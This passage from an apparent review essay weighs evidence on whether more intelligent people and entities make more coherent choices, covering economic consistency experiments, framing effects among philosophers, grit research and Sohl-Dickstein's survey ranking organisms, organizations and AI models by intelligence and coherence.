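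Tiredness and hunger don't seem to affect consistency much either. Drichoutis and Nayga cite an experiment by Castillo and colleagues, who tested morning people and evening people at the wrong time of day and found no loss of consistency. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* reports the same for hungry participants. The link between the matrices and consistency probably comes from something more lasting than a person's mental state on the day, such as how well they understand the task or how carefully they approach it.

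Schooling can change such lasting traits, and two good studies measure its effect. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* summarizes an experiment that Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2018. In 2012 they randomly chose classrooms and gave the girls in them school fees and a stipend for one year, worth about $70 per girl. Four years later, 2,812 girls from the ninth and tenth grades made choices about risk and about payments at different dates.

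The girls who received the money in ninth grade scored 3.3 percentage points higher than classmates in the comparison group for consistency in choices about risk, and 3.1 points higher for consistency in choices about time. The money also made them 8 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14 points more likely to pass a national exam. Among tenth graders, it improved neither education nor consistency, which suggests that schooling caused the ninth graders' gain in consistency. But changes in cognitive ability, preferences and personality together explained only about a third of that gain.

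A school reform in England, by contrast, raised people's qualifications and incomes but had no effect on the quality of their choices about risk. In 1972, England increased the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born after September 1, 1957. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* compares people born shortly before and after that date, using a survey in which 2,700 of them made 25 choices about risk for real money.

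Both results could be right. The Malawian girls made their choices four years after the program, while the English participants had been out of school for decades, long enough for an early advantage to fade or for the others to catch up. A year of school may also have a larger effect in a country where few girls get any secondary education. Schooling also teaches people how to read a graph and follow instructions, so its effect on consistency may not come entirely from cognitive ability.

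### When mistakes look like preferences

Burks and colleagues found that truckers with higher IQ scores were also more patient and more willing to take gambles with good odds. This suggests that ability affects what people want, as well as how consistently they pursue it. But random mistakes can create the same pattern even among people who all want the same thing.

Suppose everyone in a group has the same attitude to risk, but careful members pick the wrong option in 10% of cases and careless members in 30%. On a list of ten choices where their attitude favors the gamble eight times, careful members will take it 7.4 times on average and careless members 6.2 times, so the careless members seem more cautious. On another list of ten where their attitude favors the gamble only twice, careful members will take it 2.6 times on average and careless members 3.8 times, so the careless members seem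 bolder.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, found this reversal in a large sample of the Danish public. They could make people with lower cognitive ability look either more or less cautious than others by changing the list of choices. When the working-paper version (Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, 2013) estimated attitudes to risk while allowing some people to choose more randomly than others, the link between ability and caution was no longer significant. The gumball experiment is another reason for doubt, because its more able participants were more cautious among those who chose consistently, the opposite of what Burks and colleagues found.

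Andersson and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability is related to random decision making and not to risk preferences. This supports the link between ability and choice consistency. However, people who score low on consistency may have stable goals and make more random errors in pursuing them, rather than have contradictory goals.

### Carrying out a plan

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues investigated such misses in a game that rewards people for sticking to a strategy. In October 2025 they gave 256 people at the University of Nottingham 12 Raven's matrices and 25 rounds of the two-account task, and scored the choices in the task with the stricter fGARP test. They describe the correlation between the two scores as mild but give no coefficient. They then divided the participants in each session into four groups by consistency score, and each group played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma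 among themselves.

In each round of this game, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 units, and if both defect, each earns 25. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 and leaves the other with 12. Defecting therefore always earns more in a single round. But each round had a 75% chance of leading to another with the same partner, who could retaliate. The participants played 30 such matches, with 98 rounds in total.

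The most consistent quarter of participants were not significantly more cooperative than the rest at the start. By the last matches, they cooperated almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for everyone else, and they earned more as a result.

To find out why, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues matched each player's moves to one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat (copy the partner's last move), and grim trigger (cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for the rest of the match). They also estimated how often players failed to follow their strategy. For example, after a partner cooperates, a tit-for-tat player might mean to cooperate but click the wrong button, which is an execution error, or lose track of what the partner did and defect on purpose, which is a tracking error.

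| Estimated error rate | Most consistent quarter | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Execution errors, first half | 8.54% | 12.49% |
| Execution errors, second half | 2.42% | 8.45% |
| Tracking errors, first half | 2.64% | 3.93% |
| Tracking errors, second half | 1.82% | 3.75% |

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that choice consistency mainly affects execution, while intelligence affects tracking. Their figures only partly support the claim about consistency. In the first half of the session, the less consistent participants made about 1.5 times as many errors of each kind as the more consistent participants. In the second half, they made 3.5 times as many execution errors and twice as many tracking errors. The researchers write that tracking errors did not differ materially between the groups, but the difference was statistically significant in both halves by their own tests.

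They also repeated the analysis with a model in which players tend to keep the same strategy from one block of matches to the next. In this model, the early gap in execution errors was significant, but the early gap in tracking errors no longer was. However, the model understates the tracking problem because it counts zero tracking errors for people who always defect, who have nothing to keep track of. In the second half, about 39% of the less consistent participants always defected, compared with 14% of the most consistent. If we count only tit for tat and grim trigger, the tracking error rates in the second half are about 7% for the less consistent participants and 3% for the most consistent.

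The claim about intelligence rests on an earlier experiment. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) grouped players by IQ and found that intelligence mainly predicted tracking errors, though it was also mildly related to execution errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Proto and colleagues attribute the lower error rate of high-IQ players to better working memory. This would fit the Athens experiment, where a memory load didn't reduce consistency. But Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, who had Raven's scores for all their participants, don't report whether those scores predicted tracking errors, or whether consistency predicts execution errors among people with equal scores. Without these tests, the idea that intelligence is mainly linked to tracking errors and consistency to execution errors is a plausible guess.

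The error rates also depend on which strategies are on the list. A player who forgives one defection but punishes two in a row is following a sensible plan, but it isn't among the four, so some of the player's moves will look like errors. People also played only within their own group, so those in the less consistent groups faced more erratic partners, which makes cooperation harder for anyone.

An experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, cited by Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, gives better evidence that many inconsistent choices are mistakes. Participants often broke rules of consistent choice that they had said they wanted to follow. When they could resolve the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%.

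### Beyond the human range

These studies all compare people with each other, and people differ far less in ability from one another than from insects. We therefore can't use the correlation of about 0.2 to predict how consistent a much less or much more able agent would be.

If the trend continued at higher levels of ability, scores would soon reach the CCEI's maximum of 1. The Athens students averaged about 0.93 and scored 0.01 higher for each additional matrix they solved, so at that rate a student who solved seven more than average would score 1. The CCEI could not measure any improvement beyond that. Higher ability might still help with harder choices, but this task could not show whether it does.

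*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm with about 300 nerve cells satisfies GARP, choosing its food as if it were maximizing a utility function. The paper notes that choices can satisfy GARP without any reasoning behind them. The worm's score can't be ranked against a student's, because its choices are far simpler than dividing points between two accounts over 60 rounds. Still, the worm seems to need very little cognitive ability to make consistent choices among the few options it faces.

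## Do more intelligent people contradict themselves less and keep steadier goals?

People can be incoherent in more ways than how they split points between two accounts. They also contradict themselves about what is true and what is right, and they can spend years on goals that get in each other's way. The claim that more intelligent people are more coherent could mean that they notice contradictions in their own views more easily, hold fewer contradictory views, or have fewer goals and keep them longer. The evidence is strongest for the first of these and weakest for the third.

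### Which biases are less common among abler people?

Psychologists have documented many biases, meaning systematic departures from logic, probability theory or the rules of consistent choice. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many of the most famous biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included the framing effect (answering the same question differently when its wording changes) and the conjunction effect (judging a combination, such as "a bank teller who is a feminist", to be more likely than one of its parts). They also included anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), the sunk-cost effect (continuing a bad project because of what it has already cost) and myside bias (judging evidence by whether it favors one's own side).

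In a further experiment, more intelligent people did avoid some other biases. They were less prone to denominator neglect, in which people prefer 8 winning tickets out of 100 to 1 out of 10, even though the odds are worse, because eight is more than one. They were also less prone to probability matching, in which people guess each outcome about as often as it occurs. Suppose a die has four green faces and two red ones, and a player wins a dollar for each correct guess. Someone who always guesses green will be right 67% of the time, but many people guess green on about two-thirds of the rolls and red on the others, which makes them right only 56% of the time.

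Stanovich and West attribute the difference to what people need in order to avoid each bias, since ability can't help those who have never learned the relevant rule or don't notice that it applies. A question about dice is obviously a problem to work out, but a question about how many lives a program would save looks like a request for an opinion, and readers get no hint that the same facts could be put another way.

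Not all of these biases are contradictions. Someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket may hate waste, and a utility function could describe that. The framing effect is a much clearer case of inconsistent choice, because only the description of the options changes.

The studies that found no correlation also used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this weakens any correlation with ability. For tasks involving probability and scientific reasoning, *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35, similar to or somewhat higher than those for choices from budgets. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that tests of rational thinking correlate positively with the ability to solve new problems.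 *Overemphasized "g"*, a critical review of intelligence research, points out that psychologists need to show that measures of bias are reliable before calling them independent of IQ.

### Seeing one version or both

Most of the null results come from experiments in which each participant saw only one version of a problem. In a test of framing, researchers give half the participants one wording and the rest another, then check whether the gap between the two groups' answers is smaller among people with high ability scores. Since no participant answers both versions, the inconsistency is between the answer a person gave and the one they would have given to the other wording.

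Researchers can also give everyone both versions, usually with other questions in between. Participants who recognize the second version can then keep their answers consistent, so this design tests whether people notice a possible contradiction as well as whether wording affects them. According to *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, every study that found weaker framing effects among people with greater cognitive capacity used this design, but some studies that used it found no link.

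LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, used both designs. They measured need for cognition (how much people enjoy thinking hard), which is a different trait from ability. When participants saw only one version, the wording affected those who enjoyed thinking as much as everyone else, and asking people to justify their answers made no difference. When participants saw both versions, the wording of the first version again affected both groups equally, but those who enjoyed thinking gave more consistent answers across the two.

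So people who think more seem better at repairing contradictions they can see, but no less likely to have them. Which matters more depends on the situation. A patient usually hears either that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and has no reason to imagine the other wording. A salesperson who wanted to profit from a customer's framing effect would present only one wording at a time.

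Noticing a conflict is also easier than acting on it. Thompson and colleagues (2018) describe experiments by Wim De Neys and others in which people were sensitive to a conflict between logic and their beliefs even when they answered from belief. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* cites a study by Jakub Šrol and De Neys that compared several traits and found that knowledge of logical principles best predicted who detected such conflicts. Teaching can supply that knowledge. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tested a course on five rules of reasoning, including one about sunk costs, and found that its benefits lasted at least 16 months.

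### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Philosophers look for contradictions as part of their job, so they should contradict themselves unusually rarely. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disease was going to kill 800 people. Some participants read that program A would save 200 of them, while program B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read the same options described by the number who would die, with 600 deaths under program A. Everyone also got a similar problem about a nuclear accident, with the opposite wording.

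On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, but only 32% did when it was about lives saved. The wording was assigned at random, so at least 47% of the philosophers would have accepted the gamble under one wording and refused it under the other. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%, so at least 40% would have switched. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

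Some psychologists think people may have good reason to respond to the wording. David Mandel argues that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which makes program A better than the exact number would suggest, and that they take "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem as much as answers to the first, but it influenced them less. They also expect experts to know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

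The participants also rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch, sending it down a sidetrack where it would kill one person. The other was to push someone or, for half of the participants, drop someone through a trapdoor into its path. When the switch came before the push, 24% of participants rated the two actions as equally good or bad. When the push came first, 45% did. Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order as the other participants. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who gave equal ratings went from 26% to 56% depending on the order. Among the other philosophers, it went from 42% to 52%, though the difference between these shifts could be due to chance.

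Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before each answer and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but wording and order influenced them just as much as the others. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the boxcar cases, or that they were experts on framing effects, were no less influenced.

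The order effect may come partly from an effort to be consistent. People who have just condemned pushing someone to their death seem reluctant, a minute later, to approve of flipping the switch. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Their answers were more consistent with each other when the push came first, but the view they ended up with depended on which case they read first.

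Both groups in this experiment were highly educated, so it is better evidence about training than about cognitive ability. Still, Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers did better than others on the trick questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also cite a study in which American intelligence analysts, who assess evidence professionally, were more prone to framing effects than college students. Skill at reasoning does not seem to protect people much against contradicting themselves when they see only one side of the contradiction.

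### What people do when shown a contradiction

In the experiments on framing, researchers decide what counts as an inconsistency, but in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let participants decide. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of consistent choice and asked whether they wanted each rule used to make their choices between lotteries. On average, about 85% accepted. To check that participants weren't agreeing to everything, the researchers mixed in the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these.

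The participants then chose between lotteries themselves. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting a rule therefore did not make participants more likely to follow it. Finally, the researchers showed them each broken rule next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

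| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you choose A from A, B and C, also choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
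| Mixing the same lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never choose a dominated lottery | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, participants made other combinations of changes. The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on the rule against dominated lotteries, which produced two-fifths of the conflicts. If each rule counts equally, participants changed their choices in about 57% of cases.

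Participants mostly corrected themselves when the rule was easy to apply. The three rules at the bottom of the table involve combining probabilities, and people left over 40% of those conflicts unresolved. Yet the rule against dominated lotteries was the most popular at the start, with 90% accepting it. Some participants may not have understood why their choices broke it, even when given an explanation. Others may have thought consistency wasn't worth the effort. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

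Some people will also change their choices to fit any rule a researcher gives them. When participants accepted one of the opposite rules and then broke it, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases. The 27-point difference between this figure and the 47% is better evidence of real mistakes than the 47% alone.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the data with this comparison, giving equal weight to each participant who had broken a given rule. It found a clear excess for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about removing option C. The researchers then tested the rule about option C on 451 Americans online. Participants who had accepted this rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. The excess is real but much smaller than in the original experiment. At least 29% of the online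 participants accepted both the rule and its opposite, since 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so many of them were probably confused.

Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't regard violations of the other four rules as mistakes, but they have too few data to support that. For the rule about answering the same question the same way, participants in the original experiment changed their choices in 79% of conflicts. That rate isn't clearly higher than the rate for the opposite rule, because so few people had accepted the opposite rule that it produced only seven conflicts.

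Economists call the rule about mixing the same lottery into both options independence. An agent that maximizes expected utility must follow it, but Bayle and colleagues cite several experiments in which people kept breaking it after reading arguments for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people, who answered ten questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. When their choices conflicted with the rule, participants with below-average scores changed their choices 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%.

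The two groups resolved about the same share of their conflicts, 53% and 57%, but the more reflective participants more often decided that the rule was wrong. People who drop the rule no longer contradict their own principles, though no expected-utility calculation can explain their choices. So reflection can make people more coherent by their own standards without making them more like the utility maximizers of economic theory.

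These experiments also give people help they rarely get outside a laboratory, such as seeing their conflicting choices side by side with an explanation of the rule they broke. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that all the existing methods involve some "education" or "preaching". The philosophers who thought longer about the boxcar weren't shown their choices this way, which may be why reflection didn't help them.

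### Do intelligent people stick to their goals?

A person's judgments can be free of contradictions while their goals change every year. The best-known measure related to goal stability is grit, which *Grit* (Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues, 2007) defines as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. The paper's samples included 2,526 cadets at the West Point military academy, 138 undergraduates at an Ivy League university and 175 finalists in the National Spelling Bee. Grittier people did not have higher IQs. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the differences in how well people did, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2.

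Larger datasets show much the same result. *Much Ado about Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined 88 samples with nearly 67,000 people and found almost no correlation between grit and cognitive ability. *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues, 2019) found that among 11,258 West Point cadets, those with higher cognitive ability had slightly less grit.

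The West Point result may be a selection effect, a correlation created by how the academy chooses its cadets. Suppose half of applicants are able, half are gritty, and the two traits are unrelated. If the academy rejects only applicants with neither trait, all of the less able cadets will be gritty, since the academy rejected those who weren't, but only half of the able cadets will be. Although West Point doesn't test applicants for grit, it considers their school records, sports and leadership, and they need persistence to do well in those.

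The total grit score is also a poor measure of goal stability, because it combines consistency of interests with perseverance of effort. Someone who works very hard at a new project every six months could get an average score, and so could someone who has wanted to write the same novel for 20 years but rarely works on it. If ability had small correlations with the two parts in opposite directions, its correlation with total grit could be near zero. Credé and colleagues found that perseverance predicted performance better than consistency of interests did, so keeping the same interests contributes little to grit's usefulness as a predictor.

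The scores are also self-reported. A student at a demanding university may feel easily distracted compared with classmates who practice the violin for four hours a day. If able people tend to have more persistent friends, they may underrate their own persistence. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording people's goals every year and counting how many they keep.

### Too many interests, and goals that conflict

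Teachers and counselors have long worried that gifted teenagers have trouble choosing a career because they are good at and interested in everything. Achter, Lubinski and Benbow (1996) tested this idea in *Multipotentiality among the intellectually gifted*, using data on more than 1,000 gifted adolescents. They argued that the belief arose partly from tests that were too easy. A student who gets nearly full marks in every subject appears equally good at all of them. When the adolescents took tests made for older students and answered questionnaires about their interests and values, fewer than 5% had equally strong abilities and preferences in every area.

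This removes one reason to expect intelligent people to have unusually scattered goals. But people with distinct interests don't necessarily have unified goals. A girl who prefers physics to literature may still want to be a physicist, a mother, a champion rower and a good friend. The study also didn't compare gifted adolescents with ordinary ones, who might have distinct preferences just as often.

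Coherence depends less on how many goals people have than on whether those goals conflict. In *Conflict among personal strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) asked students to list things they were typically trying to do and to rate, for each pair, whether success in one would help or harm the other. Students whose goals conflicted more tended to be unhappier and to report more physical symptoms. They also spent more time thinking about the conflicting goals and less time acting on them.

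Very few researchers have studied whether such conflict is related to cognitive ability. Most research on conflicting goals is about well-being, and most research on intelligence is about performance at school and work. Greater ability could plausibly reduce conflict or increase it. An able person may find it easier to plan a week that leaves room for both rowing and children, but may also get more offers, each bringing a new goal to fit in. We don't have the data to say which effect is larger.

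### Why patience is not coherence

Burks and colleagues found that truckers with higher IQ scores were more willing to wait for a larger payment. But patience is different from steadiness, because impatient people can be perfectly consistent. Suppose that for Carla every month of delay takes 20% off the value of a payment. She will choose $100 today over $120 in a month, because the later payment is worth only $96 to her. If she chooses now between $100 in 12 months and $120 in 13 months, she will again take the earlier payment, because the extra month still reduces the value by 20%. When the twelfth month arrives, she will have no reason to change her mind.

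For Dan, the first month of waiting takes 30% off a reward's value, and each later month takes off only 5%. He is more patient than Carla over a year, since $100 in 12 months is worth about $40 to him and only $7 to her. But his preference changes as the rewards get closer. Today he prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12, because the extra month lowers its value by just 5%. A year later, he can have the $100 at once, while the $120 is still a month away and worth only $84 to him, so he wants to switch to the $100.

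A trader could make money from Dan. If Dan is due to receive $100 in 12 months, he will pay a dollar today to swap it for $120 in 13 months. A year later, he will pay another dollar to swap back to $100 right away. He ends up with the $100 he was originally due, minus the $2 he paid the trader. The trader can't do this to Carla, however impatient she is.

Stanovich and West (2014) consider it irrational to overvalue short-term rewards at the expense of long-term well-being. That is a criticism of what Carla wants. She may well regret how little she saved, but her choices are more consistent than Dan's. So a link between IQ and patience isn't evidence that intelligent people are more coherent. The more consistent choices that these truckers made about payment dates are better evidence, but they don't show that anyone kept to a plan.

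## What did researchers find when they ranked entities by intelligence and coherence?

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein tried to compare the coherence of different kinds of entities, such as humans and ants, or a parliament and one of its members, by asking scientists to rank a mixed list of organisms, people, institutions and AI models. Studies of cognitive ability can't be used for these comparisons because they only compare people with other people.

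He wanted to test an assumption he found in arguments about misaligned AI, that a machine far more intelligent than us would also be *supercoherent*, meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. He thought people were evidence against it. So were the AI models of the time, whose strange behavior almost never served some other clear goal and often depended on trivial details of how a user phrased a request. More generally, an agent that maximizes a utility function must make everything it does serve that function, which he thought should get harder as the agent becomes more complex.

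### How the survey worked

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. All had a PhD or were working on one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed one type of entity: well-known AI models of varied capability, non-human organisms, well-known people of varied intelligence, and institutions such as corporations, governments and non-profits. The lists had 60 entries in total, including ants, an oak tree, the US Congress and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

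In the question about intelligence, Sohl-Dickstein asked raters to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively each entity uses the intelligence it has, and so to judge something closer to its potential. This matters for organizations because a ranking by results would partly measure how well they coordinate internally.

He phrased the question about coherence in three ways, hoping to make it clearer. He asked raters to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For AI models, he asked them to consider how the finished model behaves, not how it was trained.

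Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions against bias. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and he let them choose the entities so that he couldn't pick convenient ones. Each rater received the list in a different random order. Nobody ranked both traits, because someone who had already ranked the entities by intelligence might have adjusted the coherence ranking to fit a theory about how the two are related.

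The list of people was narrower than Sohl-Dickstein had planned. The participant who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid, so the people on it were of about average intelligence or higher. It also included fictional characters, which Sohl-Dickstein had agreed in advance to analyze separately. Their rankings were too noisy to interpret, because some raters placed them among real people and others put them at the very bottom for intelligence.

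### What the rankings looked like

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks each entity received for intelligence and coherence. Within each group (living things, organizations and AI models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The trend was strong for living things and AI models and weaker for organizations.

The relationship between intelligence and coherence is less clear when all the entities appear on one chart, because each category follows its own line. Raters considered AI models far less coherent than living things of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, since extra intelligence lasts in a species only if its members use it to survive and reproduce. He adds that something similar might apply to institutions, in which case those that have survived longest should be more coherent than others of equal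 intelligence.

He is wary of reading much into comparisons between categories. At least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual human, because organizations are made of humans and the rater had no other idea how to compare them. Some of the intelligence rankings also look odd. A reader of the published data found that only two of the five raters had ranked GPT-3 above an oak tree.

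The survey provides little evidence on whether more intelligent people are less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein plotted people together with other living things, so the plot could show a trend from sea anemones to humans even if there were no trend among humans. A reader who looked at the people separately thought they gave the hot mess theory little support. Experiments on economic choice, which measure people's behavior directly, weakly suggest that more intelligent people are more coherent, with correlations of around 0.2 between cognitive ability and choice consistency.

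The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories, but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the trends are still large compared with the uncertainty in the average ranks. Random disagreement would tend to hide a trend, because it pulls every entity's average rank toward the middle of the list.

Disagreement about what the question meant is a bigger problem. Suppose two of the six coherence raters took "coherent" to mean "simple" and produced the intelligence ranking in reverse, while the other four sorted the list at random. The average of all six would have a correlation of about −0.7 with intelligence. With one such rater and five sorting at random, it would be about −0.4. Sohl-Dickstein published the anonymized data, so anyone could check how many of the six individual rankings show the trend.

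He calls the survey a pilot experiment, based on subjective judgments from a small group of people with similar backgrounds, and describes its results as suggestive rather than definitive. He still concludes that the results should make us worry less about a superhuman AI pursuing the wrong goal.

### Opinions about a vague word

The survey found a negative correlation between *ratings* of intelligence and *ratings* of coherence, which is different from a correlation between the traits themselves. Using separate raters for each trait doesn't solve this problem, because both groups have the same stereotypes. Politicians, for example, have a reputation for incoherence that sea anemones don't have.

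Sohl-Dickstein defends surveying people's intuitions on the grounds that neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted objective measure, and that the arguments he questions also rely on intuitions about these fuzzy concepts, applied to superintelligent machines. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply assumes that smarter means more single-minded. It is weaker against Omohundro, who expects consistency because competitors exploit agents whose preferences contradict each other. Neuroscientists' impressions of how coherent an ant is have no bearing on whether that argument is sound.

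The three phrasings of the coherence question also cover different things. The phrasing about a single fixed utility function covers choice consistency and goal stability, and many readers will also think of goal unity. The phrasing about self-undermining behavior is mostly about internal coordination. A large university that teaches, does research, runs a hospital and fields a football team has little goal unity, but it may do all four without any of them harming the others. Ants' behavior, by contrast, seems to have one purpose because each ant follows a simple rule, which is to stay on the scent trail of the ants ahead, but if the trail forms a loop, they can walk in circles until they die.

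A rater thinking of the first phrasing would rank the ants above the university, while a rater thinking of the last might do the reverse. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that his raters may have interpreted the question differently, and that this makes it unclear what the coherence ranking measures.

### Simple things and versatile ones

People may also call something coherent because it is easy to describe. A ball rolling downhill fits the description "minimizes its height" perfectly, but few people would say that it has goals. An oak tree seems devoted to growing and making acorns, but if we put it in a box with a lever that releases water, it will die without pressing the lever, whereas a rat may learn to press it. The rat seems messier because a full description of its behavior would be longer, but it is much better at pursuing a goal when circumstances change, which is what matters in arguments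 about advanced AI.

Sohl-Dickstein himself also suggests that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but that their behavior looks more random to us because we understand fewer of the reasons for it. If so, the survey's coherence ranking partly reflects how well the raters understood each entity.

Versatile agents also have more chances to contradict themselves. An agent that chooses among three things can have only one cycle, like the academic with the three contracts. Ten things form 120 groups of three, each of which could produce a cycle. Suppose two agents are equally careful, with a 1% chance of a cycle in any group of three. The agent with three options will almost certainly look consistent, while the agent with ten will have 1.2 cycles on average. Counting contradictions would therefore make the second agent seem less coherent, even though both agents contradict themselves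 equally often relative to their opportunities to do so.

Some critics of the survey attribute this to surroundings. They argue that we judge an entity by what it does where we usually find it, and that intelligent things turn up in a wider variety of places, so we see them behave in more varied ways. But many simple things live in more places than clever ones do. Ants live on every continent except Antarctica, while sloths live only in a few kinds of tropical forest. Amoebas live almost everywhere that people do and in many places that people don't, such as the mud at the bottom of ponds.

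So the variety must come from the behavior, not the surroundings. A person in a kitchen can cook, argue, repair the sink or write a poem, while an amoeba in the same kitchen can do very little. This difference could explain much of the trend from amoebas to humans. It explains the trend among organizations less convincingly, since a small charity and a large government ministry both consist of people who can do all these things.

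### Which organizations does anyone think of?

A list of well-known organizations leaves out the obscure ones, and this alone can create a negative correlation between intelligence and coherence. An organization may become well known because it is very capable or because it pursues one clear purpose so persistently that people remember it, while an organization with neither quality probably stays unknown.

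Suppose, for example, that we score nine organizations from 1 to 3 on capability and on coherence, and each has a different combination of scores. The correlation between the two traits is then exactly 0. Now suppose that people have heard of an organization only if its two scores add up to at least 4. This excludes the organization that scores 1 on both traits and the two that score 1 on one trait and 2 on the other.

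| Capability score | Average coherence of all nine organizations | Average coherence of the six known ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Among the six organizations that remain, the correlation between capability and coherence is −0.5. The only weak organization people know is highly coherent, because otherwise they wouldn't have heard of it. The strongest organizations are famous whatever their coherence, so their average coherence stays at 2. A rater who judged all six perfectly would report that more capable organizations are less coherent, although no such relation exists among all nine.

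The same filter can also turn a positive correlation negative. Suppose two organizations, instead of one, have each pair of matching scores (1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3), making 12 organizations. The correlation between capability and coherence is now 0.25. If we again drop every organization whose scores add up to less than 4, the correlation among the remaining eight is −0.29.

These numbers show that a selection effect could explain the result for organizations, but not that it does. Nobody knows how much an organization's fame depends on its capability or coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein had asked for a diverse list, not a list of famous organizations. Filtering by capability alone would not create a correlation in this example, because dropping every organization with a capability score of 1 would leave the correlation at 0. For the selection effect to occur, coherence must also help an organization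 become known. That seems plausible for a charity with one memorable cause, but less so for a government, which people know because they live under it.

The AI models and people on the lists were also well known, so the same doubt applies to them. It hardly applies to the animals and plants, since an oak tree, for example, isn't famous for its capability or coherence. Natural selection might have produced a similar pattern if species that were neither intelligent nor coherent died out, but the negative correlation between the two traits among the surviving species would still be real.

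The four lists were also short, averaging 15 entries each, which is a further weakness. With 15 unrelated pairs of scores, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in 20. The error bars on Sohl-Dickstein's charts reflect only the differences between raters, so they don't show how much the trend might change with a different set of organizations. A researcher could address both problems by drawing a few hundred names at random from a register of companies or charities, though the raters would then need time to learn about unfamiliar organizations.

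### Could the raters be right?

Even some people who reject Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions about AI think his raters noticed something real. Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it was probably better coordinated then. A company of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to know what the other is doing, while a company of 10,000 has almost 50 million. Two teams in the large company can easily build the same product without knowing it, which would be hard if everyone worked in one room.

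Learning can have a similar effect on one person. A student who memorizes a chapter of theorems can solve the exercises at the end, and so is better at mathematics. But the student may not see how the new theorems relate to the old ones, or recognize problems outside the book where they would help. Until the student makes those connections, a smaller share of their knowledge works together than before.

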